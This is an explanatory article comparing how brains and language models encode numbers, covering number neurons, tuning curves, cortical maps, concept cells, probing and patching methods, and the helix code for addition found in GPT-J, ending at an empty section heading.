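# Number Concepts in Brains and Language Models, and Whether Language Models Have Concepts

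## What is meant by a concept, a number and a representation

Number concepts are ideas that people use to count, compare and calculate, such as seven, even and larger than. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied how humans and other animals acquire these concepts and how brains encode them. Computer scientists have recently begun to look for number codes inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both lines of research are relevant to a question that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch first posed as a student in 1917: what is a number, that a man may know it, and what is a man, that he may know a number?

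In the lecture *What Is a Number, That a Man May Know It* (1960, usually dated 1961 by later writers), McCulloch borrowed Bertrand Russell's definition of a number as the class of all classes whose members match one to one. Seven, for example, is the class of every collection that matches the days of the week. No one can survey all those collections, but McCulloch held that it is enough to know the rule for testing any one of them. To explain how a person can know a number, he turned to neurons. A neuron either sends an impulse or does not, so he treated each impulse as a proposition that is true or false. He and Walter Pitts had argued in 1943 that suitable networks of such units could pick out any pattern of signals in their input. He thought this result held for machines "man-made or begotten", and Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) have since asked the same question about language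 models in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*

Number is a good test case for comparing brains and language models. It is abstract, because seven sounds, seven sticks and seven steps are all cases of seven but have little or nothing in common for the senses, as *Representation of visual numerosity information during working memory in humans* points out. It is also exactly defined, so an experimenter can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is much harder with an idea like freedom. Researchers have taken measurements in both brains and models. Valério, Debray and colleagues (2026), in *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, scanned 20 adults while they compared integers and fractions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found units whose activity followed numerical size in all 17 language models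 it studied.

### Number, numeral and numerosity

The mark 7 and the word "seven" are numerals, symbols that vary between scripts and languages. Both stand for the number seven. Seven dots on a screen have a numerosity, the number of items in the set, whether or not anyone has a symbol for it. Dos Santos and Dutilh Novaes (2021), in *Numerosities are not ersatz numbers*, describe numerosity as a magnitude and number as the scale that measures it, so the two are related somewhat like length and metres.

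Infants and many animals respond to numerosity without having any numerals. Pantsar (2024) reviews the evidence in *Proto-arithmetical Abilities*. Adults take in sets of up to four dots at 40 to 200 milliseconds per item, but slow to 250 to 350 milliseconds once they have to count. McCulloch had put this boundary at six. People can also estimate larger sets without counting, but only roughly. Six-month-olds who have grown used to eight dots react when sixteen appear, but not when twelve do. Whether they notice a change depends on the ratio between the two quantities, in keeping with Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the quantities' size. Pantsar therefore reserves "number" for exact concepts and uses "numerosity" for what infants and animals track.

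Some psychologists doubt that infants respond to numerosity at all, because changing the number of dots always changes something else, such as their total area or density. Pantsar concedes that no single experiment can control for everything and relies on combined evidence from several senses. For example, after hearing a series of tones, newborns look at an array of items for a different length of time depending on whether the number of items matches the number of tones. This is the right kind of evidence for abstractness because, according to *A generalized sense of number*, a truly abstract sense of number should cover any set of separate items, whether presented at once or in sequence, and through any of the senses.

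A child can also know the number words without understanding the numbers they stand for. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (Silver, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes a girl of two and a half who counts her crackers, "one, two, three", and hands over all three when her father asks for two. She does not yet know the cardinality principle, which is that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. Children typically grasp it only at three or four, many months after they can recite the words. Until then they learn the meanings of the first few number words one at a time, first "one", then "two", then "three".

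Understanding seven therefore involves several things, and a brain or a language model might encode some of them without the rest. Seven has a size, a little more than five and far less than seventy. It has a place in an order, after six and before eight. It is the cardinality of some sets, such as the days of the week. Its parity is odd, and it can be used in arithmetic, so that adding three makes ten. Researchers study size and order separately. *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing* reports populations of neurons in the human brain that respond to an item's position in a sequence. Understanding also keeps growing after a child can count. Valério and colleagues note that most seven-year-olds struggle with the idea that there are numbers between 1 and 2, which college students find obvious.

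### Three views of what a concept is

"Concept" is harder to define. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) begins with the logician Gottlob Frege's complaint that people use the word sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical sense, and sometimes perhaps in a confused mixture of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) distinguishes three main views of what concepts are.

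The usual view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, which are physical items that carry content, as printed words do, and that thoughts are built out of them. Someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy, and Cathy taller than Ben, can combine the parts of these beliefs to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. Supporters say that building thoughts out of concepts explains how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. Daniel Dennett objects that most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although they have never considered the matter.

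Other philosophers hold that concepts are abilities. On this view, someone has the concept of a cat if they can tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. Having the concept of seven would include being able to count out seven spoons. Michael Dummett argued that a mental representation of a cat would itself need interpreting, so positing one explains nothing. Critics reply that abilities need explaining too, and that the best explanation will probably involve representations.

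A third group, following Frege, takes concepts to be abstract objects. On this view they are the meanings of words, which many people can share and which can exist without anyone having them in mind. Different meanings can pick out the same thing. For example, "the only even prime" and "the sum of one and one" both pick out the number two, but they present it differently. Christopher Peacocke adds that one concept may have different mental representations in different people, and that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire. This view has difficulty explaining how a mind can have access to something outside the world of cause and effect. Defenders say that people "grasp" meanings, which critics regard as a metaphor that needs explaining.

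These views can be combined, for instance by holding that a mental representation is the concept of seven because it expresses a certain abstract meaning. A working definition that doesn't choose between them is that a concept is whatever lets a thinker treat many different cases as cases of one thing and use that in further thought. What else a concept requires is disputed. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use narrower technical definitions, and some philosophers would abandon the word altogether.

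### How language models and brains carry information

A language model works on numbers throughout. Software first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits. In the models that Marjieh and colleagues tested, every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, often thousands long, learned in training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the list at each position separately. The model adds the results to the list and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token.

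The list at one layer for one token is an activation. It is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. An embedding is the same wherever its token occurs, but later activations depend on context, so 911 in a sum and 911 in a sentence about a phone call can end up at different points. Training adjusts the network until it predicts text well, without programmers deciding what the entries mean, so researchers have to discover whatever code for numbers emerges.

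A biological neuron signals with brief electrical impulses. Each impulse is all or nothing, so the neuron varies its signal mainly through its firing rate, the number of impulses per second. Suppose a neuron fires fastest when an animal sees four dots, somewhat more slowly at three or five, and hardly at all at one or ten. Other neurons, or an experimenter with an electrode, can then get information about the number of dots from its rate. The graph of the rate against the number of dots is the neuron's tuning curve. Researchers have recorded neurons with such peaked curves in humans, monkeys and crows, according to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*. The rate of one such neuron may not be enough to identify the number, since three dots and five dots may produce the same rate.

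Information can be stored in single units or in the pattern across many. For example, a device that stores a number from 0 to 7 could use a single-unit code, with eight units of which exactly one is on at a time. With a population code, it could use only three units and binary notation, so that seven is on-on-on, five is on-off-on and four is on-off-off. No single unit in this code stands for five, although the last unit is on for every odd number and so carries parity by itself. If one unit fails, the eight-unit device loses one number, whereas the three-unit device, if it is the last unit that fails, can no longer distinguish any odd number from the even number just below it.

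Neuroscientists once debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", neurons that would respond only to one's grandmother. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that most have abandoned this idea in favour of codes spread over many neurons. Units in artificial networks also often respond to several unrelated things, and a network can encode more features than it has units, though this causes some interference between the features. Valério and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis about the brain, in which each concept is a point in the space formed by the activity of millions of neurons and related concepts lie close together. Activations in a language model have the same geometry, so the two can be compared.

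### Probes and interventions

An activation can vary with a number without representing it. According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories require a representation to carry information about the thing it represents, to influence behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and to be capable of being inaccurate. A representation is therefore an internal state that stands for something, accurately or inaccurately, and affects what the system does because it stands for that thing.

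A probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about some property, such as the size of a number in the text. A researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier or regression to predict the property from them. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b on some examples and tests them on others. If the probe predicts well on the test examples, the property is decodable, and w gives a direction in activation space along which the property varies.

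However, a good score can mislead. A probe may memorise which words go with which label, so researchers also run control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. The probe may also pick up something that only accompanies the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. With the right equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

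Networks can carry information they have no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. In a comparison on the full task, probes of networks that started with random embeddings scored only 60 to 63 per cent.

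Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting part of an activation (ablation), adding a direction to it (steering), or replacing it with an activation from another run (patching). In an example from Millière and Buckner, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is", stores its activations, and then runs it on "The capital of Germany is". If replacing one component's activation with the stored one makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. The stored activation is also, in a sense, wrong about the new input, which bears on the requirement that a representation can err. Brain lesions and electrical stimulation are rough counterparts in neuroscience, but they give researchers far less control.

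A small experiment shows how much the results of probes and interventions can differ. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. In this example, the depth of nesting after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at about 0.67, but deleting the depth direction did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one.

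Depth could therefore be decoded from the models, even though they could do without the direction that encoded it. Further tests indicated that the probed directions help determine where attention goes, so the direction was not entirely unused. The models had only two layers, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between what can be decoded and what a model relies on might be smaller in tasks that combine several variables. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap outside toy models, using a probe that reads truth and falsehood from a language model's activations. The features that aligned best with the probe's direction were mostly not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed that behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen for alignment alone.

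Recordings from neurons have the same limitation. A cell whose firing rate rises and falls with the number of dots carries information about numerosity, but the recording alone does not show whether the animal relies on that cell to make a choice.

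## How neurons in the brain encode number

Number neurons respond most strongly to a particular number of items. They occur in humans, monkeys and crows, and *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* (Zanon, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports them in zebrafish larvae three days after fertilisation. Tuning to number therefore doesn't require language or schooling.

### Neurons with a preferred number

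In a typical experiment, a monkey sees a display of dots, remembers the number for a second, and then sees another display. It earns juice by releasing a lever when the two numbers match. The experimenters vary the size and arrangement of the dots, and in some displays they hold the total area or the density constant, so that the monkey can rely only on the number. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from 352 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while two monkeys did this task with one to five dots. The firing rates of 131 neurons depended on the number while the dots were visible, and the firing rates of 111 depended on it during the delay.

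A neuron's preferred numerosity is the number at which its tuning curve peaks. Neurons that prefer larger numbers have wider curves. The monkeys' mistakes followed the same pattern. They often confused adjacent numbers but rarely distant ones, which psychologists call the numerical distance effect. They also needed a bigger gap to tell two numbers apart when both were large, which is the numerical size effect.

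These effects have two common explanations. The brain might space numbers evenly, as on a ruler, with more noise for larger numbers. Or it might space them logarithmically, so that equal ratios take up equal distances, with the same amount of noise throughout. Both explanations predict wider curves for larger numbers, but the predicted shapes differ. If the spacing is even, each curve should be symmetric on an ordinary number axis. If it is logarithmic, each curve should fall more steeply towards small numbers than towards large ones on that axis, and be symmetric only on a logarithmic axis.

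To compare the two, Nieder and Miller fitted a Gaussian, a symmetric bell curve, to the neurons' average responses on each axis. On a measure where 1 is a perfect fit, the linear axis scored 0.72 and the logarithmic axis 0.89 while the dots were visible, and 0.84 and 0.96 during the delay. The logarithmic axis fitted better both times, but the differences are modest because a slightly lopsided curve still fits a bell shape fairly well. Two milder forms of compression, based on power functions, fitted nearly as well as the logarithm. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the scale is compressed than that it is exactly logarithmic. Compression may help neurons cover a wide range of numbers.

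### The tuning curve as a formula

A Gaussian tuning curve on a logarithmic scale has a simple formula, which Jeong, Soch and colleagues (2026), in *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps*, use to model brain scans:

r(n) = exp( −½ × [ (ln n − ln μ) / σ ]² )

In this formula, n is the number of dots shown, μ is the neuron's preferred numerosity, and σ is the width of the curve on the logarithmic scale. The response r is a fraction of the neuron's maximum, so it equals 1 when n = μ. Nieder and Miller measured how far the number had to move from the preferred one before a neuron's response dropped to 75 per cent of its peak. This distance averaged between 0.20 and 0.33 of the smaller number, which corresponds to σ between about 0.24 and 0.38, so 0.3 is a reasonable example value.

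For a neuron that prefers four dots, the formula gives these responses:

| Dots shown (n) | ln n − ln 4 | Divided by σ = 0.3 | Response r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.288 | −0.96 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 2.31 | 0.07 |

A neuron tuned to four dots responds more to five dots than to three, even though both are one away from four, because 5/4 is a smaller ratio than 4/3. It would respond equally to two and eight dots, since two is half of four and eight is double.

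The response depends only on the ratio of n to μ, because ln n − ln μ equals ln(n/μ). A neuron that prefers eight and has the same σ therefore responds to 6, 10 and 16 dots exactly as the first neuron responds to 3, 5 and 8. Its curve is twice as wide on a linear axis. It stays above half its maximum from about 5.6 to 11.4 dots, compared with about 2.8 to 5.7 for the first neuron.

This leads to Weber's law, which states that the smallest noticeable difference ΔI divided by the quantity I is a constant, called the Weber fraction. If neurons are spread evenly along the logarithmic scale and are equally noisy, then telling 8 dots from 10 is as hard as telling 4 from 5, because the ratio is the same. Gustav Fechner went further and proposed that the sensation of a quantity grows with its logarithm, S = k log I, which also predicts the lopsided curves.

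The Weber fraction can be measured from behaviour alone. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* gives a value of 0.55 for both humans and macaques when they compared displays of 4 to 30 dots, shown too briefly for the humans to count. For a reference display of ten dots, this gives discrimination thresholds of about 6.5 and 15.5 dots. Crows did much worse, at 1.42, but their test used wider gaps between numbers and so required less precision.

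Nieder and Miller found that the monkeys' choices were about one and a half times as sharply tuned as the average neuron's response, and this ratio stayed nearly the same for every number. They suggest that the monkeys relied on their most sensitive neurons. The nearly constant ratio is some evidence that the neurons and the behaviour are linked, but it does not show that the monkeys used these particular cells.

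### Neurons that rise or fall with number

Other neurons have no preferred number and fire either faster or slower as the number of items grows. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded 57 neurons in a part of the monkey parietal cortex (towards the back of the brain) involved in planning eye movements. They showed 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots in the region of the visual field to which each neuron responded. The monkey didn't need to judge the number, only to look at a target on the other side.

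Firing increased steadily with number in 14 neurons and decreased in 17. From 2 to 32 dots, it changed by an average of a little over 20 impulses per second in each group. The effect appeared within 100 milliseconds and did not depend on the size, density or colour of the dots. The monkey could also predict from the number of dots how much juice it would get, so Roitman and colleagues changed which number went with the smaller reward between blocks of trials, and firing continued to vary with number.

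Computational models had predicted neurons like these before anyone found them. In a model by Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, a first stage represents each object with the same amount of activity, regardless of the object's size. "Summation" units then add up this activity, so their output grows with the number of objects. "Numerosity" units respond to particular ranges of the total. A later model by Tom Verguts and Wim Fias also has a summation stage and combines its outputs by addition and subtraction.

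Subtracting one neuron's steadily rising response from another's can produce a peak. For example, if one summation neuron fires more with each dot up to four and then levels off, while another is silent up to four and fires more with each dot after that, a third neuron that the first excites and the second inhibits will respond most to four dots. Changing where the slopes begin and end could produce a neuron that prefers any other number. Roitman and colleagues suggest that the neurons they recorded supply this kind of input to number neurons. Their recordings show that neurons with the right slopes exist, but not that they drive the neurons with peaks.

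The two types can also be hard to tell apart. If an experiment stops at five dots, a neuron whose firing would have kept rising looks as if it prefers five. To avoid this, Nieder and Merten, in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities* (2007), trained two monkeys on numbers up to 30. About 29 per cent of 519 prefrontal neurons were selective for number while the dots were visible. Their preferred numbers covered the whole range, and all their response curves had peaks. In earlier experiments, prefrontal neurons had encoded the frequency of a vibration on the skin with steadily rising or falling firing rates, so Nieder and Merten conclude that the code may depend on the task and the kind of quantity.

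### Recordings from people

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments. Esther Kutter, Florian Mormann, Andreas Nieder and colleagues have used these electrodes to look for number neurons in the medial temporal lobe. This region on the inner side of the temporal lobe includes the hippocampus and is best known for its role in memory. The areas most closely associated with number are in the parietal and frontal cortex, which probably supply the medial temporal lobe with information about quantity.

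Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded 585 neurons in nine patients doing simple addition and subtraction. The first number in each problem was between 1 and 5, and appeared either as dots or as an Arabic numeral. While patients saw and remembered this number, 92 neurons (16 per cent) were tuned to the number of dots, whatever their layout. Only 16 neurons (3 per cent) were tuned to the numeral, whatever its font. Six neurons were tuned to both, about twice as many as expected by chance, and four of these responded most to the same number in both formats. Dots and numerals activated largely separate groups of neurons.

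The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the number from the firing of each group and tested it on new trials. It was right 65.6 per cent of the time for dots and 38.8 per cent for numerals, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When it misidentified the number of dots, it usually chose a nearby number, but its errors on numerals hardly depended on how close the numbers were.

Accounts differ on whether neurons tuned to a numeral also respond to its neighbours. The 2018 paper's abstract describes the code for numerals as categorical, which suggests that a neuron tuned to 3 responds equally to 2 and 5. However, in the University of Tübingen's press release, *Nerve cells in the human brain can "count"* (2018), Mormann says that these neurons do respond to neighbouring digits, "but only very weakly". The results in the body of the paper support him. Responses dropped sharply from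 the preferred numeral to all others, then declined slightly further with numerical distance. The activity of the whole group of neurons also differed more between distant numerals than between close ones.

Kutter and colleagues use this weak effect to argue that numerals get their meaning by becoming linked to an older sense of quantity. If a neuron responded only to the shape of a 3, we would not expect it to respond more to 2 than to 5. The argument is reasonable, but a faint trend in 16 neurons is weak evidence for it.

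The patients also had to remember whether to add or subtract. Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) analysed this part of the task in *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, again with 585 neurons from nine patients. The instruction was either a sign, + or −, or a German word, "und" or "weniger". After it appeared, 20 neurons fired differently depending only on the operation, some more for addition and others more for subtraction. In the delay that followed, 31 neurons did. A classifier using the activity of hippocampal neurons correctly identified addition 74 per cent of the time and subtraction 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The neurons encoded the operation whether the instruction was a sign or a word.

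The hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex encoded the operation differently. In the hippocampus, a classifier trained on one moment of a trial still worked later in the trial, so the same neurons kept the same preferences. In the parahippocampal cortex, it worked only around the moment it was trained on, because the neurons carrying the information kept changing. The 2018 study also looked for neurons tuned to the answer to the sum and found no more than expected by chance. The patients got nearly every sum right, so their brains must have represented the answers somewhere, or at some time, that this analysis missed.

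The patients also made too few errors for researchers to compare the firing of number neurons on correct and incorrect trials. In monkeys, this comparison helps to show whether the animal relies on those neurons. The evidence is more direct for the parietal and frontal cortex, where electrical stimulation during surgery has temporarily stopped people from counting and calculating. This shows that those regions matter for arithmetic, but not which code they use.

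### A boundary near four, and the case of zero

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people judge the number of items in small sets, of up to about four, with a separate mechanism or with the one they use to estimate larger sets. A single mechanism might be precise enough to avoid errors with small sets. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues studied this question in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers* (2023), using recordings of 801 neurons from 17 patients. The patients saw zero to nine dots for half a second and judged whether the number was odd or even. Of the neurons, 121 were tuned to the number of dots.

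The tuning curves were equally narrow for neurons that preferred 0, 1, 2 or 3, and widened only from about 4 or 5. Under a purely logarithmic code, they would widen steadily from 1 upwards when plotted on a linear axis. Neurons that preferred the small numbers also fired below their resting rate when other numbers appeared, while neurons that preferred 4 or more returned to their resting rate. Kutter and colleagues propose that inhibition between neurons sharpens the code for small numbers. A classifier identified the numbers with accuracy above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Its errors were mostly confusions among small numbers or among large ones, and the clearest boundary between the two groups lay between 4 and 5. In a separate comparison of firing patterns, the boundary lay between 3 and 4.

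These results favour two mechanisms, at least in the medial temporal lobe. But Nieder and Merten had found no such boundary between small and large numbers in the monkey prefrontal cortex, where a single logarithmic scale fitted both. Kutter and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may not exist in other parts of the human brain.

Zero has no logarithm, which is a problem for the formula. A neuron that fires for an empty display might also be responding to the absence of anything to see, rather than encoding a number. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) tested this in the same 801 neurons in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*. Of the 121 neurons tuned to dots, 25 preferred the empty display, about twice as many as preferred any other single number. These 25 fired more for one dot than for two, which would be unexpected if they only distinguished nothing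 from something. Kutter and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode zero as the smallest quantity.

The patients also judged numerals in this experiment. Fifteen neurons were tuned to numerals, and six of these preferred 0. Those six also responded more to 1 than to 2, but the difference was not significant under a second statistical method, probably because there were so few cells. Across the tuned neurons as a group, activity for the empty display formed a separate cluster from activity for one to four dots, but activity for the numeral 0 was not separate from activity for the other numerals. This could mean that learning a symbol for zero helps people treat it as an ordinary number.

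Only five neurons in the 2024 study responded selectively to both dots and numerals, and only two of them had the same preferred number for both. The researchers consider it unlikely that this region has neurons that detect a number regardless of format. However, they cite another 2024 study, by Benjy Barnett and Stephen Fleming, which measured the brain's magnetic fields and found a code for zero in the association cortex at the back of the brain. This code carried over from empty sets to the symbol for zero.

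### Maps of number in the cortex

Brain imaging covers much more of the brain than electrodes can, but in far less detail. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. Even with a powerful scanner, a single recording site is a cube about 1.75 millimetres across that contains some 250,000 neurons. The site's preferred numerosity is a kind of average over those neurons, so it can be a fraction such as 2.3.

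In *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges*, Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues (2021) used this method to scan eight people as they looked at up to 64 dots. They found six areas where preferred numerosity changed gradually across the cortical surface, much as neighbouring patches of visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of a scene. Small numbers took up more of each area than large ones, and sites that preferred larger numbers had wider tuning curves.

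Cai and colleagues argue for a single mechanism because the maps ran continuously from small numbers to large ones, whereas later work found a boundary near four. The two results may be compatible, since they come from different regions and an average over 250,000 neurons might hide a change that is visible in individual cells. Such a change in the medial temporal lobe may also have more to do with attention or memory than with number itself, since attention and memory are both limited to about four items.

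Jeong and colleagues tested whether the brain uses the same maps for numbers that people see and numbers that they hear. Twelve people saw groups of one to five dots and, in a separate session, heard sequences of one to five beeps. The log-Gaussian formula described responses to both. In each half of the brain, the researchers found six areas tuned to the number of dots and two others, in the superior temporal and premotor cortex, tuned to the number of beeps. No area was tuned to both. The sound maps were about a tenth the size of the visual maps, and only the sound map in the temporal cortex appeared in most participants.

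Sight and hearing therefore seem to encode number in the same way but with different neurons. The hearing result needs a follow-up, because some of the tuning could be to duration. Each beep and the pause after it always lasted a tenth of a second, so five beeps took longer than three. The task may also have mattered. Participants only listened for an occasional odd tone, whereas monkeys that had to match a number of sounds to a number of dots did have neurons in the frontal and parietal cortex that responded to the number of sounds. Some of their prefrontal neurons combined the two senses.

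### Concept cells

Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to very different representations of the same thing, at least when it is a familiar person or place. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy and colleagues showed epilepsy patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One neuron in the hippocampus fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a mask as Catwoman, and her written name. In 2009 the same group reported neurons that also responded to a person's spoken name. Researchers now call these neurons concept cells.

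Their discovery revived the debate about grandmother cells. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues deny that the neurons they found each respond to only one thing. A patient would recognise many thousands of things, but an experiment can use only about a hundred pictures. If each neuron responded to just one thing, researchers would almost never show the right picture. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006, from how often researchers did find a response, that a given picture activates about half a per cent of neurons in the region. For someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would then respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

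Some of the things a neuron responds to may be related. When researchers retested a neuron that had responded to Jennifer Aniston the day before, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. In a 2015 experiment by Matias Ison, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried, neurons that responded to a person began to respond to a landmark after patients had seen the person pictured there, sometimes only once. Quian Quiroga takes this as evidence that these neurons, called concept cells, help form memories by linking one idea to another.

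The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that such findings do not rule out grandmother cells. On his view, a neuron can encode one person and still fire a little for others who resemble her or are connected with her, and many neurons can encode the same person. This makes his hypothesis harder to test, because a response to Kudrow could mean either that the neuron encodes both actresses or that it encodes only the other one and fires because the two are associated. To tell which, researchers would need to know how other parts of the brain use the neuron's signal.

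A concept cell for seven would respond to seven dots, the numeral 7 and the word "seven". Among 801 neurons in their 2024 study, Kutter and colleagues found two that had the same preferred number for dots and numerals. These were the closest they found to concept cells for number, though they did not test number words. They may have missed better examples because the electrodes reached only a tiny fraction of the cells in one region. In an earlier experiment by Ilka Diester and Nieder, monkeys learned to associate shapes with numbers of dots, and neurons in their prefrontal cortex then responded to a shape according to the number it stood for. Similar neurons might exist in the human frontal or parietal cortex.

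Even a neuron that responded to seven in every format would carry only part of what a person knows about seven. One hippocampal neuron in the 2023 study fired most for seven dots, but like other number neurons it also responded to nearby numbers, so its firing rate could not distinguish seven from six or eight. The researchers excluded any neuron that separated odd from even numbers, so this one could not indicate that seven is odd either. The neurons for addition and subtraction were a separate group. No neuron or group of neurons found so far is the concept of seven. Knowing that seven is odd, that it comes after six and that adding three makes ten must depend on many groups working together, and researchers have mostly recorded neurons one region at a time.

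## Periodic codes for numbers in language models

A number neuron responds most to one range on a scale from small numbers to large ones. Language models also represent a number's size, but their most closely studied number code works more like a set of dials. Each dial turns as the number grows and returns to its starting point after a fixed interval, such as 2, 5 or 10.

### Storing a number on circles

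If a clock hand moves a tenth of a turn each time a number goes up by one, it returns to its starting position after ten steps, so it points the same way for 6, 36 and 196. Its position shows only the last digit. A hand that makes half a turn at each step shows only whether the number is odd or even, and a hand with a period of 5 shows only the remainder after division by 5. Together, these two hands also give the last digit. For example, 6 is the only digit that is even and leaves a remainder of 1. A hand that takes 100 steps to go round shows roughly where a number lies between 0 and 99.

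A network can store the position of each hand as two values, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine four such circles with a term that simply grows with the number:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

Here a is the number and h(a) is the predicted activation. B(a) is a list of nine values, and C is a table of weights that turns those values into a full activation and is fitted by regression. In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, an activation has 4,096 entries. A single circle plus the linear term would trace a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so they call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

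For 36 and 37, the formula gives these values:

| Part of B(a) | 36 | 37 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 36 | 37 | 1, on a scale from 0 to 99 |
| Period 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2.00 |
| Period 5 | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | 1.18 |
| Period 10 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 |
| Period 100 | (−0.64, 0.77) | (−0.68, 0.73) | 0.06 |

This code makes 36 similar to 37 in size and to 46 in last digit. Two points on one of these circles can be at most 2 apart. Adding one to 36 moves it that full distance on the odd-even circle, but hardly at all on the period-100 circle or the linear scale. Adding ten moves it only on the period-100 circle and the linear scale, because ten is a multiple of the other periods, 2, 5 and 10.

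The distances in the activation itself also depend on C, which stretches some parts more than others. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods were generally larger, so the jump between odd and even is less pronounced than in the table. Even so, this code separates neighbours far better than a tuning curve does. A neuron that preferred 36 dots, with the width from the earlier example (σ = 0.3), would respond to 37 dots at more than 99 per cent of its maximum.

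### Does the model use the helix?

To find the periods, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded GPT-J's activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform. The transform splits a sequence of values into waves and gives the strength of each. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 (known as Fourier features) were especially strong. The activations also had a linear trend from 0 to 99, which broke off at 100, so GPT-J may encode three-digit numbers separately.

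The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. The wave with period 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, and they included period 100 partly because people count in tens. The stronger evidence comes from patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. At the best layer, the real activation for the new number raised the score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the linear term raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

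A formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, so they also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order. That helix had no effect on the answers. Deleting the original helix from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. The helix also fitted the activations for the input numbers in two other models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The helix worked less well on some other tasks. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised GPT-J's score by 5.16, while keeping the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse than those directions on division by 5 and on a simple equation. GPT-J therefore encodes something about numbers that the helix leaves out. For addition, the helix captures most of what the model uses, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose an algorithm that adds numbers by rotating the circles.

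### Fourier features and digit circles

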